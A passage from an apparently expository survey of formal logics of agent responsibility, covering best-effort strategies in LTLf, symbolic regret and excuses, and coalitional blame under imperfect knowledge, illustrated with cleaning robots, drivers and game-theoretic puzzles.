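Before acting, an agent cannot know which column of the table it is in. It can still compare strategies across all of them, and two ideas from the automatic construction of strategies turn out to match the two kinds of passive responsibility. A strategy is *dominant* for a goal if it dominates every other strategy, which means that it succeeds whenever any strategy would. It is *best-effort* if no other strategy strictly dominates it. The central theorem of De Giacomo and colleagues is that, under a given strategy,

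- the agent anticipates passive responsibility for an outcome exactly when the strategy is not dominant for avoiding that outcome;
- the agent anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when the strategy is not best-effort for avoiding it.

The proof follows mostly from the definitions. An agent anticipates passive responsibility when, against at least one permitted environment strategy, its own strategy lets the outcome happen and some alternative avoids it. The agent's strategy then does not dominate that alternative, so it is not dominant. For inexcusable passive responsibility, the alternative must also dominate the agent's strategy. Since the alternative does at least as well against every permitted environment strategy and better against this one, it strictly dominates the agent's strategy, which is therefore not best-effort. Both arguments also work in reverse.

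The theorem is useful because best-effort strategies always exist, whereas dominant ones are rare. In the plant example, no strategy is dominant for "exactly once", because it would have to succeed both on a dry day and on a day with rain only in the evening. The robot cannot tell these days apart when it makes its last decision, yet it must water once on the first and not at all on the second. So the robot risks passive responsibility whatever it does, but it can always avoid the inexcusable kind. If the goal is instead that the plant gets no water at all, never watering is dominant, because watering guarantees failure and the robot cannot stop the rain.

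If some strategy guarantees the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee it, and if a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. An agent that always picks a best-effort strategy therefore guarantees the goal when it can, avoids ordinary passive responsibility when that is possible, and always avoids inexcusable passive responsibility. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* concludes that the inexcusable notion is more useful for designing agents. This seems right for choosing between strategies, because ordinary passive responsibility can't help an agent choose when every strategy risks it.

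One can also recognise a best-effort strategy step by step. At any point in a history, the agent's position is *winning* if some strategy guarantees the goal from there, *losing* if no strategy can achieve it, and *pending* otherwise. A best-effort strategy guarantees the goal from every winning position it reaches and keeps success possible from every pending one. After the robot waters on a dry morning, its position is pending. Watering again in the evening would make the position losing, so the strategy of watering both times is not best-effort.

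Under the same test, an agent's responsibility can depend on the exact wording of the goal. If rain and a watering in the same half-day counted as one watering, a robot that had done nothing on a dry morning would be in a winning position, because it could guarantee exactly one watering by watering in the evening. A robot that never watered would waste that position and would no longer be excused.

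### How hard is it to check?

De Giacomo and colleagues separately measure how the difficulty grows with the size of the formula for the outcome, the environment specification, and the agent's strategy.

| What to check | Growth with the outcome formula | Growth with the environment specification | Growth with the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active responsibility** | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
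| **Anticipated passive responsibility** | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| **Anticipated inexcusable responsibility** | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |

A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, although it may take exponential time. A problem in 2EXPTIME may take time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. For n = 5 that is about four billion, and for n = 6 it is about eighteen billion billion. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

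The growth comes from translating formulas into automata. The deterministic automaton for a formula, in which each input leads to exactly one next state, can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Checks for active and passive responsibility can use a smaller, nondeterministic automaton for the outcome and explore it piece by piece. Checking whether a strategy is best-effort involves solving a game, which requires the larger, deterministic automaton.

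Checking passive responsibility on a history has the same computational complexity as checking anticipated passive responsibility, and the difficulty grows only polynomially with the length of the history. In practice, then, long logs and large strategies are manageable, but long rules may not be. The environment specification is the most likely to cause trouble, because a realistic description of what the world may do is seldom short. When the environment's strategy is known exactly, the problem is solvable if that strategy is a finite machine, but De Giacomo and colleagues leave the problem's exact complexity open.

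Their result for inexcusable responsibility on a history is less secure. It depends on a theorem that reduces the question to whether the agent's strategy was best-effort against only the environment strategies that fit the history. But the agent's strategy produces that same history, and so the bad outcome, against all of these. Any alternative that might have avoided the outcome then strictly dominates the actual strategy, so the agent has no excuse. By this test, the robot that watered only in the morning would have no excuse after the evening rain, which contradicts the definition and the worked example. The one to rely on is the definition, which compares strategies across all the environment strategies the specification permits.

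Worst-case complexity may not reflect how long a computation typically takes. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) implemented three methods for computing best-effort strategies, using compact encodings of the automata. The fastest outperformed leading tools that look only for strategies guaranteed to succeed. These methods find a good strategy rather than judge a given one, but an agent that wants to avoid inexcusable responsibility needs to find such a strategy. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so finding a best-effort strategy is no harder in the worst case than finding a guaranteed one.

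### Everything permitted counts as possible

These verdicts depend on an assumption about what the agent should have considered. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that, when choosing, the agent knows nothing about the environment beyond the specification and treats every permitted environment strategy as possible. They assume this because the environment need not be rational, and the agent knows this. The assumption is natural for an engineer who wants a machine to be ready for anything, but less natural as a standard for judging whether an agent has an excuse.

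One problem is that likelihood plays no part. If the specification permits rain, a robot that never waters a plant has an excuse, because leaving the plant alone was the right thing to do in some permitted weather. The robot has the same excuse in a desert as in a rainy city, although most people would call the desert robot negligent.

The other problem is that some of the permitted possibilities are very strange. A fourth strategy for the robot is to do nothing in the morning and water in the evening only if the morning was dry. This succeeds on dry days and on days with rain only in the morning, whereas watering only in the morning succeeds only on dry days. If the weather does not depend on what the robot does, the fourth strategy strictly dominates watering only in the morning, and a robot that waters in the morning just before the day's only rain has no excuse.

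Yet in the model, watering only in the morning counts as best-effort, because the specification also permits weather that stays dry if the robot waters in the morning and rains twice if it does not. Only the morning watering works against such weather. Any LTLf specification that permits all four kinds of ordinary weather, whatever the robot does, must also permit this kind, because a specification accepts or rejects each history separately, and ordinary weather could also produce every history that this weather could produce.

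The assumption fits better when the environment consists of people or other machines, which do react to what an agent does. When it is mostly nature, an agent escapes responsibility too easily. Whether an agent is responsible can also depend on how the specification is worded. In *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, a robot that waters a plant in the morning is actively responsible for the plant's getting water if rain is only possible under the specification, but not if rain is certain, because the plant would then have got water anyway.

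### From one agent to several

Mu and Najib point out that this account covers a single agent from its own point of view and treats everyone else as part of the environment. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest extending it by giving each agent its own environment, made up of nature and the other agents. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, by Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, extends the active notion and the ordinary passive one to coalitions whose members move simultaneously. A coalition is actively responsible for an outcome if its joint strategy guarantees that the outcome eventually occurs, no smaller group within it could have guaranteed this, and the outcome was avoidable. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone outside it followed the same strategies.

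The passive version doesn't exclude unnecessary members, so adding bystanders to a responsible coalition produces another responsible coalition. Karimian and colleagues therefore advise looking only at the smallest ones. They also take the strategies of agents outside the coalition as given, so anyone with only a log of what happened must still decide what those agents would have done if the coalition had acted differently.

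## What if one course of action settles several outcomes at once?

A robot that follows a single strategy may finish some of its jobs and fail at others. The definitions so far apply to each job separately and don't specify how to combine the results. Parker and colleagues (2024) address this question. In their running example, a cleaning robot called Anna has five jobs, and a passer-by called Ben may help or hinder its work.

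### Why single verdicts do not add up

Take two of the jobs, watering the plants and emptying the bins, and suppose for now that Ben makes no difference. Anna may have up to four strategies:

| Anna's strategy | Plants | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | dry | full |
| **Water only** | watered | full |
| **Empty only** | dry | emptied |
| **Do both** | watered | emptied |

Suppose Anna does nothing. If the only other strategy was "water only", Anna is responsible for the dry plants but not for the bins, which would have stayed full anyway. If "empty only" was also available, Anna could have prevented either failure, but not both. If "do both" was available too, Anna could have prevented both.

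The obvious rule holds Anna responsible for a set of failures whenever she is responsible for each of them. A stricter rule requires that a single alternative would have prevented them all.

| Strategies available | Adding up single verdicts | Requiring one alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing, water only** | dry plants | dry plants |
| **The same, plus empty only** | dry plants and full bins together | either failure, but not both together |
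| **All four** | dry plants and full bins together | dry plants and full bins together |

Adding up gives the same verdict whether a robot has three strategies or four, although it could have done only one job with three and two jobs with four. Parker and colleagues therefore impose a *consistency* requirement. An agent is responsible for a set of outcomes only if all of them happened and one alternative strategy would have prevented them all while the other agents' strategies stayed the same.

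A consistent set can still be misleading if it leaves out some outcomes. Suppose Anna swept the floor but left the plants dry and the bins full, and Anna's only alternative was to water the plants and empty the bins but leave the floor unswept. "Dry plants and full bins" is a consistent set, but it omits the clean floor Anna got in exchange. Under the *completeness* requirement, the set must include every one of the agent's values on which the actual and alternative histories differ, whether the difference is good or bad. Here the complete set is "plants dry, bins full, floor swept".

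The published wording of completeness is too weak, because it asks only that some strategy agree with the actual one on everything outside the set. The actual strategy always agrees with itself, so every set passes. The requirement has force only if the alternative is the same one that consistency refers to, and the definition of responsibility that Parker and colleagues go on to give ensures that it is. Let *a* be the agent's actual strategy, *a*′ an alternative and *b* the strategies of the others. Let Sat(*a*, *b*) be the set of all the agent's values, and negations of values, that are true in the history that *a* and *b* produce. Then the agent is responsible *via a*′ for the set

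Sat(*a*, *b*) without Sat(*a*′, *b*).

For each alternative course of action, one lists how every value turned out and removes the results that would have been the same under that alternative. The agent is passively responsible for the set that remains. Because different alternatives can leave different sets, the agent may be responsible for several sets without being responsible for their union.

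### Ranking the outcomes

The set "plants dry, bins full, floor swept" is mixed, and judging it requires a way to rank the values. Parker and colleagues write each value as an LTLf formula and sort the formulas into priority levels. A set's score at a level is the number of values there that it lists as satisfied minus the number it lists as violated. The set with the higher score at the top level is better, and ties are decided at the next level down. If Anna's three jobs have the same priority, the mixed set scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the empty set's score of 0. If sweeping has its own level above the other jobs, the mixed set scores 1 at that level and is better than the empty set.

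The ranking comes from *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022). In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker prefer it to numerical weights because, with weights, enough minor values such as politeness could outweigh a major one such as safety. They illustrate the ranking with a childcare robot that has one toy and looks after two children. If the top priority is that each child has a toy, the robot should give the toy to one of them. If the top priority is that both children have the same number of toys, the robot should keep it.

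Within a level, however, the ranking depends on how finely someone divided the list of values. If sweeping the floor and watering the plants are one value each, they count equally. If someone splits "the floor is clean" into "the north hall is clean" and "the south hall is clean", a robot that must choose between the floor and the plants should choose the floor, though nothing in the building has changed.

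### What counts as an excuse?

Suppose an agent is responsible via *a*′ for a set that is no better than the empty set. An *excuse* for having chosen *a* over *a*′ is a strategy *b*′ open to the others against which *a* would have had a strictly better outcome than *a*′, judged on all the values together. As with single outcomes, *b*′ need not be likely. If the agent has no excuse for preferring *a* to *a*′, it is inexcusably responsible for the set. (One version of the paper calls this "weak responsibility", which is unfortunate because *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* uses "weak" for the ordinary passive notion.)

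An agent who is at fault when judged on a single outcome may not be at fault when all the values are judged together. Suppose Anna has time either to water the plants or to empty the bins and sweep the floor, whatever Ben does, and she chooses the bins and the floor. If only the plants count, Anna is inexcusably responsible for leaving them dry, since watering would certainly have prevented that. But if all three jobs count, watering would have been the worse choice, so Anna did nothing that needs excusing.

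An excuse of this kind is easy to come by. Anna may have botched four jobs and still be excused because, had Ben acted differently, its strategy would have finished one job more than the alternative. Parker and colleagues consider a *strong excuse*, which requires that the agent's strategy could have beaten the alternative by at least as wide a margin as it actually lost by. They reject it because it leads to circular advice, as in this case, where the numbers are jobs finished:

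| | Ben's strategy 1 | Ben's strategy 2 | Ben's strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna's strategy A** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Anna's strategy B** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Anna's strategy C** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If Anna follows B and Ben follows strategy 1, Anna finishes three fewer jobs than it would have with A. B never beats A by more than two jobs, so Anna has no strong excuse and should apparently have preferred A. The same reasoning favours B over C, and C over A. Anna can therefore be faulted for following any of the three strategies, so it cannot use the stricter standard to choose between them.

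### Regret without utilities

Before acting, Anna needs to compare strategies rather than histories. Parker and colleagues borrow the idea of *regret* from decision theory, where Leonard Savage and Jürg Niehans introduced it independently around 1950. An agent's regret is the difference between what it got and the best it could have got, given what everyone else did, so a mediocre result causes no regret if nothing better was possible.

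Regret is usually a difference between two numbers, but *symbolic* regret is a set of statements. The regret from one history to another is the same set as before, containing whatever was true in the first and would have been false in the second. The *anticipated regret* of a strategy is the worst-ranked such set across all the agent's alternatives and everything the other agents might do. A strategy is *regret-minimising* if no other strategy has a better-ranked anticipated regret.

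Symbolic regret is slightly closer to numerical regret than its name suggests. An appendix to the paper shows that comparing two regret sets at a given priority level amounts to comparing how many more values the agent could have satisfied at that level. With only one level, the ranking is the same as for ordinary numerical regret with one point per value, but the sets also record which jobs went wrong.

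It matters that the worst case is a single history. One strategy might always finish four of Anna's five jobs, with the missed job depending on Ben, while another always finishes the same three. If we pool every failure Anna might be responsible for, the four-job strategy can look worse because it has three possible failures and the other has two. Parker (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, found this flaw in a rule that compares plans by pooling. Looking only at the best case also fails, because Ben may do something that makes Anna's choice irrelevant, and every strategy then seems blameless.

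### Minimising both kinds of responsibility

A strategy is *non-dominated* if it meets the best-effort condition for all the values at once. Parker and colleagues' main result is that a strategy minimises both anticipated passive responsibility and anticipated inexcusable responsibility exactly when it is both regret-minimising and non-dominated.

These two conditions can come apart. Suppose three of Anna's jobs have equal priority and Anna has three strategies:

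| Anna's strategy | Finished if Ben helps | Finished if Ben hinders | Worst regret | Non-dominated | Regret-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rely on Ben** | plants, bins, floor | nothing | two jobs | yes | no |
| **Work alone** | plants, bins | plants, bins | one job | yes | yes |
| **Cut corners** | plants, bins | plants | one job | no | yes |

If Anna relies on Ben and he hinders, she is responsible for both the dry plants and the full bins, because working alone would have dealt with both. She has an excuse, since relying on Ben would have been better if he had helped, but she risked a larger failure than she needed to. If Anna cuts corners, she never leaves more than one job undone. But when Ben hinders, she has no excuse for the full bins, because working alone is never worse than cutting corners. Working alone avoids both the unnecessary risk and the failure without an excuse.

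Passive responsibility is directly linked to regret because the two are the same set and have the same worst case. Inexcusable responsibility is linked to dominance for the same reason as with a single outcome. If an alternative would have done better than a non-dominated strategy in one case, it does worse in another, and that other case gives the agent an excuse for not choosing it.

A strategy that meets both conditions always exists. If another strategy dominates a regret-minimising one, such as cutting corners, the dominating strategy does at least as well in every case, so its worst regret can't be greater. We can therefore switch to the dominating strategy and repeat until nothing dominates the current one. This process must end because there are only finitely many distinct strategies over a fixed number of steps.

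This argument works only if the ranking of two outcomes stays the same after crossing off whatever they share with a third. Counting by priority level has this property, but Parker's earlier paper gives a ranking that lacks it. Suppose sweeping normally matters more than mopping, but emptying the bins causes spills that make mopping more important. Anna will empty the bins either way and has time for one other job. Mopping gives the better outcome, but the regret comparison crosses off the bins because she empties them in both cases, and so it ranks sweeping higher. Parker and colleagues suggest that their model could use other rankings, but the guarantee does not hold for all of them.

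It is less clear whether an agent should minimise its worst regret. If Ben almost always helps, relying on him finishes three jobs on most days, while working alone finishes only two. Parker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that avoiding inexcusable responsibility may be enough for some applications. That seems the safer requirement, because an agent never has a reason to choose a dominated strategy, but not every situation calls for the caution of minimising the worst case.

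In Parker's simulations, caution helped an agent whose partner acted at random, but optimism did better when both agents were of the same type and gave the values the same weights. Two agents each picked one of four actions, which satisfied or violated four values at random, and Parker ran each pairing of agent types 100,000 times. With shared weights, a pair of optimists, who choose by the best case, averaged 33.2 points, and a pair that minimised consistent regret averaged 21.9. With a random partner, the regret-minimiser scored 13.7 and the optimist 9. The simulations also support the consistency requirement, since agents whose regret met it outscored agents that added up single verdicts, with every type of partner and under all three sets of weights. But the agents acted only once, in a world with no structure, so the margins may not carry over to a real building.

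### What the model takes for granted

Everyone in the model knows the starting state and what each action does, and a strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far. An accuser can therefore name a strategy that a real robot could not have followed. For example, Anna cannot follow the strategy "water the plants only if Ben has not" without being able to see what Ben did.

The model also uses only one list of values, Anna's. Ben may have aims of his own, but the model does not use them to predict his behaviour or to judge him. Judged by Anna's list, he would be responsible for a dirty floor and get no credit for whatever he was trying to achieve. Parker and colleagues think the model fits best where agents have different goals but do not directly compete, as with a cleaning robot and the people around it. The agents in the model also do not respond to one another's efforts to avoid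 responsibility, but Mu and Najib let each agent take its own responsibility into account and look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

The agents also cannot agree on a plan, which can lower their scores. In Parker's simulation with identical weights, a planner that chose both agents' actions averaged 48.5 points, compared with 33.2 for the optimists. When Anna could ask Ben to move, she would do better to ask than to prepare for everything he might do.

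Finally, someone must already have turned the values into formulas. Parker and colleagues leave this step out, though they suggest that an agent built on a large language model could in principle do it. The childcare example shows how much the choice of formula can matter. Grandi and colleagues write equality as "eventually always, the children have equal shares", which in a finite history depends only on the last moment. If one child has both toys all afternoon and hands one over at the end, the history still fully satisfies equality. A formula is also either true or false of a history, so once a robot has broken a "never" rule, breaking it again makes no difference to that formula.

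### Acting through someone else

Anna might also cause a mess through Ben's actions. Suppose it parks its trolley in front of a bin, and Ben, who would otherwise have used the bin, drops his cup on the floor. The passive test holds Ben's strategy constant, but that strategy includes how he reacts to Anna. So Anna is passively responsible for the litter, just as it would be if it had dropped the cup itself.

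*Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor, 2015) uses STIT logic to define *influence-based responsibility*, which an agent bears when it causes another agent to commit a violation. The definition is meant to capture an accomplice's legal responsibility. *The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (Sartor and Lorini, 2021) extends the analysis to the conditions under which influencing others amounts to controlling whether values are promoted or harmed.

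Parker and colleagues point out that these notions satisfy neither consistency nor completeness. An agent responsible relative to a set of values is not necessarily responsible for everything in the set. Whether the agent has an excuse depends on which values it controls, not on whether another strategy dominated its own.

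## How much power and knowledge must a responsible agent have had?

Under Parker and colleagues' definition, an agent can be held responsible for a failure if some strategy would have prevented it, even one that depends on things the agent could not see. A fairer definition would require that the agent had the power to prevent the failure and knew how to use it.

### Power on its own

Bulling and Dastani, in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (2013), consider only power. They hold a coalition responsible for a state of affairs if it can preclude it, meaning that its members have a combination of actions that prevents it whatever everyone else does. Two parties with a joint majority in parliament are responsible for a law because together they could block it. This holds even if the law never passes, since the definition depends on what the coalition can do rather than what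 it did.

The model is a *concurrent game structure*, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to each agent in each state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of actions. All agents act at once, so the structure can represent the simultaneous decisions that Shi's trees cannot. It also allows a return to an earlier state, which suits systems that keep running.

Here too, the definition has to exclude unnecessary coalition members, and Bulling and Dastani compare two ways of doing so. In the strict version, the responsible coalition must be part of every coalition that could have prevented the outcome. In the weak version, it only has to be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it could have prevented the outcome.

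In Bulling and Dastani's example, two drivers will crash if both of them drive, and a relative of Driver 2 could also prevent the crash by poisoning Driver 2. Each of the three can prevent it alone, so each is weakly responsible. Nobody is strictly responsible, because no coalition that can prevent the crash is contained in all the others. Later models use the weak version, since under the strict one nobody is responsible whenever two separate groups each had the power to prevent the outcome. The example also shows that this power establishes little by itself, since the relative, who poisoned nobody, is as responsible as the drivers. Bulling and Dastani accept this because their notion of responsibility has no moral content.

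To judge conduct, Bulling and Dastani add evidence about what some of the agents did and delete everything in the model that contradicts it. They hold a coalition responsible if it is then no longer a minimal coalition that can prevent the outcome. Evidence that Driver 1 drove removes Driver 1's power to prevent a crash, so Driver 1 was incautious even if no crash followed. But if the evidence is that Driver 2 waited, a crash is impossible, so even the empty coalition "can prevent" it, and Driver 1 is no longer a minimal coalition. Driver 1 therefore counts as responsible because of what Driver 2 did, which Bulling and Dastani say cannot happen. It would be better to check only whether the coalition has lost its power to prevent the outcome.

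### Knowing which code opens the safe

Power is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a safe. Anyone in front of it is physically able to enter the right code, and may know that a right code exists without knowing what it is. These are different claims:

- whatever the right code is, there is something the person could enter that would open the safe;
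- there is something the person could enter that would open the safe whatever the right code is, as far as the person knows.

Only someone who knows the code satisfies the second claim.

In a game tree, an *information set* is a set of points that the agent to move cannot tell apart. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with drawing straws, which decided a tied council election in Northumberland in 2017. Alice holds a long and a short straw without showing which is which, and Bob takes the left or the right one. The two possible arrangements are the two points in Bob's information set. At each point, one of Bob's actions would get him the long straw. By Shi's backward induction, he could therefore have forced a long draw and is counterfactually responsible for drawing the short straw, which is hard to accept.

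A *uniform* strategy picks the same action at every point in an information set. "Take the left straw" is uniform, but "take the long straw" is not, because the long straw may be on either side. A uniform strategy can still succeed by luck, as when the agent takes the left straw and it happens to be the long one. To know how to get a result, an agent needs a uniform strategy that works from every point the agent cannot rule out.

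### A logic of knowledge and blame

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, turn this requirement into a logic for one-shot games. In their example, a car and a self-driving truck with failed brakes approach a junction. To avoid a collision, the car must speed up if the truck is slow and slow down if the truck is fast. The car's driver can see the truck's warning lights but cannot judge its speed. She slows down when she should have sped up, and the vehicles collide. One of her available actions would have prevented the collision, but she did not know which, so she is not to blame. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would be to blame for the same collision.

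Formally, a coalition C is to blame for φ if

1. φ is true, and
2. C had a joint action that would have made φ false from every starting state that C could not distinguish from the actual one.

The coalition can be responsible for φ without knowing that φ came true. For example, a murderer who never learns that the victim died is still to blame for the death.

Write B(C, φ) for "C is to blame for φ" and K(C, φ) for "C knew beforehand that φ would be true". Naumov and Tao give a set of axioms from which one can derive every formula that is true in all such games. One of these axioms is

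if B(C, φ), then K(C, if φ then B(C, φ)).

A coalition that is to blame for an outcome knew before acting that it would be to blame if that outcome happened, because it had an action that would prevent the outcome from every state it considered possible. This is an attractive property for a standard of blame, since nobody can be blamed because of a fact they had no access to.

Another axiom concerns two coalitions, C and D, with no members in common. Suppose C cannot rule out being to blame for φ, and D cannot rule out being to blame for ψ. If φ or ψ then happens, C and D together are to blame for "φ or ψ", because they could have combined their actions to prevent both.

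Naumov and Tao do not require coalitions to be minimal, so adding anyone to a blameworthy coalition produces another blameworthy coalition. They argue that this matches ordinary usage, since a headline that blames millennials for the decline of American cheese does not imply that no millennial likes the cheese. People may talk about generations this way, but it makes the verdict less useful to anyone trying to find out whose choice mattered.

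### The king and the four pills

In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) apply uniform strategies to groups that act over several steps. A group is *forward responsible* for a state of affairs at a given state if it has a uniform strategy for avoiding that state of affairs from then on, and no smaller group within it has one. The group is *backward responsible* if the state of affairs occurred, the group had such a strategy at some state on the history, and no smaller group within it had one at any state on the history.

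In their example of a murder, four leaders, whom we can call North, East, West and South, visit a king. North has a pill with 1 gram of poison and East has one with 3 grams. West has a pill with 3 grams of antidote and South has one with 5 grams. A gram of either substance cancels a gram of the other, and a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. North and East have access to the king's wine first, and West and South later, but nobody sees what anyone else does. All four drop their pills in the wine, and the king dies from a surplus of 4 grams of antidote. The table gives the surplus in every case.

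| Already in the cup | West and South add nothing | Only West adds a pill | Only South adds a pill | Both add pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | none, lives | 3 antidote, lives | 5 antidote, dies | 8 antidote, dies |
| **North's pill** | 1 poison, lives | 2 antidote, lives | 4 antidote, dies | 7 antidote, dies |
| **East's pill** | 3 poison, lives | none, lives | 2 antidote, lives | 5 antidote, dies |
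| **Both pills** | 4 poison, dies | 1 poison, lives | 1 antidote, lives | 4 antidote, dies |

No leader alone could have guaranteed the king's survival, but four groups could have. West and South could have done so together, since the king lives in every row where West adds a pill and South does not. North and South could have done so by both not using a pill, and so could East and South. North, East and West could have done so with only East using a pill. These four groups are backward responsible for the death.

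The example is a good test of power, but the leaders' ignorance makes no difference to the result. The same four groups would be responsible if West and South had seen everything. Yazdanpanah and colleagues say that North and West are not a responsible group because they lacked knowledge. But even if West could have seen into the cup, the two could not have saved the king if East had held back and South had used a pill, because they had no control over East.

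Yazdanpanah and colleagues also state that a group is backward responsible exactly when it was forward responsible at some state on the history. Under their definition of minimality, every backward responsible group was forward responsible at some state, but the converse fails. At the start of the clemency game, the Board and the Governor together form the smallest group that can guarantee Beach's release, so the pair is forward responsible for his imprisonment. If the Board then recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, the Governor alone could have guaranteed the release at the second step. The pair is therefore no longer minimal, and only the Governor is backward responsible.

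Baier and colleagues find a more serious problem. The group's strategy has to be uniform, but it only has to work from the actual state. Suppose we write matching pennies as a tree in which Player 1 moves first and Player 2 then moves without seeing Player 1's choice. Player 1 picks heads and Player 2 picks tails. "Heads" was a uniform strategy for Player 2 and would have worked from the actual state, so Player 2 is responsible for the mismatch. Player 1 is not, because neither of Player 1's choices could have guaranteed a match. Neither player knew the other's choice, yet putting Player 2 first in the tree would reverse the verdicts.

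### Three notions and a three-player game

Baier and colleagues avoid this by requiring a strategy that works from the whole information set. They define three notions of responsibility for a bad event, and in each case the responsible coalition must be minimal:

- **Forward responsibility** belongs to the game as a whole. The coalition has a strategy that avoids the event from the start, whatever the others do.
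- **Strategic backward responsibility** belongs to a history in which the event occurred. At some point on it, the coalition had a strategy that would have avoided the event from every point it could not tell apart from that one.
- **Causal backward responsibility** is the passive notion applied to a coalition, with chance events held fixed along with the others' strategies.

An extended version of matching pennies illustrates all three. Player 1 chooses between two modes. In mode A, Players 2 and 3 each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, everyone sees the result, and Player 3 picks a side. The bad event is again that the two sides differ.

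No single player is forward responsible. Player 3 comes closest but can copy the coin only in mode B and has to guess in mode A. Players 1 and 3 are forward responsible together, because Player 1 can choose mode B and Player 3 can then copy the coin. Players 2 and 3 are too, because they can agree on heads for mode A and Player 3 can copy the coin in mode B. Players 1 and 2 are not, because Player 3 can make them fail in either mode.

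Backward responsibility depends on what happened. Consider two histories, along with what the players would have done in the other mode:

| What happened | What would have happened in the other mode | Strategic | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A: Player 2 picks heads, Player 3 picks tails | Player 3 would have copied the coin | 1 and 3 together; 2 and 3 together | 1, 2 and 3, each alone |
| Mode B: the coin lands heads, Player 3 picks tails | Players 2 and 3 would both have picked heads | 3 alone | 1 and 3, each alone |

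In mode B, Player 3 saw the coin and could have matched it, so Player 3 alone is strategically responsible. Player 1 is also causally responsible, because choosing mode A would have led to a match. But Player 1 had no way of knowing that, so it would be odd to blame Player 1.

### What does a group know?

For a group, unlike a single agent, we also have to ask whose knowledge counts. Suppose two guards each know a different half of a safe's code. Neither knows the whole code alone, but if they can talk, they know it between them.

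Baier and colleagues assume that the members of a coalition pool their information, so a coalition can tell two points apart if any member can, and it remembers everything its members have seen and done. Naumov and Tao's logic of blame also pools what members know about the starting state. Gladyshev and colleagues instead require that everyone in the group knows which joint action works, and Bulling and Dastani define a coalition's knowledge in a similar way. Unless we pool the guards' knowledge, they are not responsible for a safe that stays shut. Pooling is reasonable if they had a chance to talk but unfair otherwise.

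Baier and colleagues have a technical reason for pooling players' information, which a simple game can illustrate. An outsider shows a coin to Player 2, and Player 3, who has not seen it, must match it. Without pooling, "Player 3 picks heads" is still a strategy for the pair, and it works once Player 2 has seen heads. "Player 3 picks tails" works in the same way if the coin shows tails. The pair would therefore be strategically responsible for every mismatch, even though it had no strategy at the start that guaranteed a match, since Player 3 can't tell which one to follow. With pooling, Player 3 can use what Player 2 saw, so the pair can guarantee a match.

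Once members pool what they know, there is an exact link between responsibility in a game and responsibility in its histories. The link requires *perfect recall*, which means that no player forgets what that player has observed or done. Baier and colleagues prove that in such games a coalition is forward responsible exactly when

1. for every history in which the event occurs, the coalition contains a strategically responsible group, and
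2. no smaller group within it meets condition 1.

In the three-player game, Players 2 and 3 together meet condition 1 because the pair is responsible for every mismatch in mode A, and Player 3 is responsible for every mismatch in mode B. Player 3 alone does not meet it, because Player 3 alone is not responsible for every mismatch in mode A.

One direction of the proof is easy, since a strategy that avoids the event from the start could have avoided it in any history. The other direction uses the first information set in each bad history from which the coalition could have avoided the event. Perfect recall ensures that no history passes through two of these sets, so the strategies that start from them never conflict and can be joined into one. Every bad history passes through one of the sets, so the joined strategy avoids the event. A designer can therefore tell from the game which coalitions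 will always contain somebody responsible, without checking each history.

Pooling also makes responsibility easier to check. It turns the problem into a two-player game between the coalition and everyone else, so Baier and colleagues can check in time polynomial in the size of the game tree whether a given coalition is responsible. In the model of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, where each member follows a separate uniform strategy, the same check is NP-hard.

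### Agents who forget

Some procedures are designed to make people forget information, as when a judge tells a jury to disregard a piece of evidence. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao show that the usual definition of a known strategy can give the wrong result in such cases.

An agent may know that a sedative will leave her confused for a while, but that whatever she does while confused, she will come round in time to prevent a bad outcome. She has a reliable plan, then, before she takes the sedative. But the usual backward induction requires one action that works at every point she cannot tell apart from her own while sedated. Some of those points may belong to different situations, so there may be no such action, and the procedure fails to find her plan. Naumov and Tao therefore add a rule that an agent need not know what to do at a point if every action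 there leads to a point from which the agent can still succeed. If she takes the sedative and then lets the bad outcome happen, she is responsible for it.

### Does the knowledge condition reward ignorance?

If ignorance excuses agents, they seem to benefit from staying ignorant. Suppose the driver at the junction could have learned the truck's speed by radio but kept the radio off. When she had to choose between slowing down and speeding up, she didn't know which would work, so she is excused under a one-shot model.

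One reply is to start the model earlier. Before the junction, she could have switched on the radio and then done whatever the message required. This strategy is uniform, because the message lets her tell the two speeds apart, and it prevents the collision in both cases. She is therefore responsible under definitions that consider every point on the history. Philosophers call this approach "tracing". In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, her responsibility is derivative, because she met the conditions for it earlier but not at the time.

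Tracing works well when finding out was easy and certain to help, but less well otherwise. If the radio fails once in a thousand times, switching it on no longer guarantees that she avoids the collision, and she is fully excused again. A model that starts early enough to include the radio may also include the option of staying at home. That option would also have prevented the collision, so she would be responsible even if the car had no radio.

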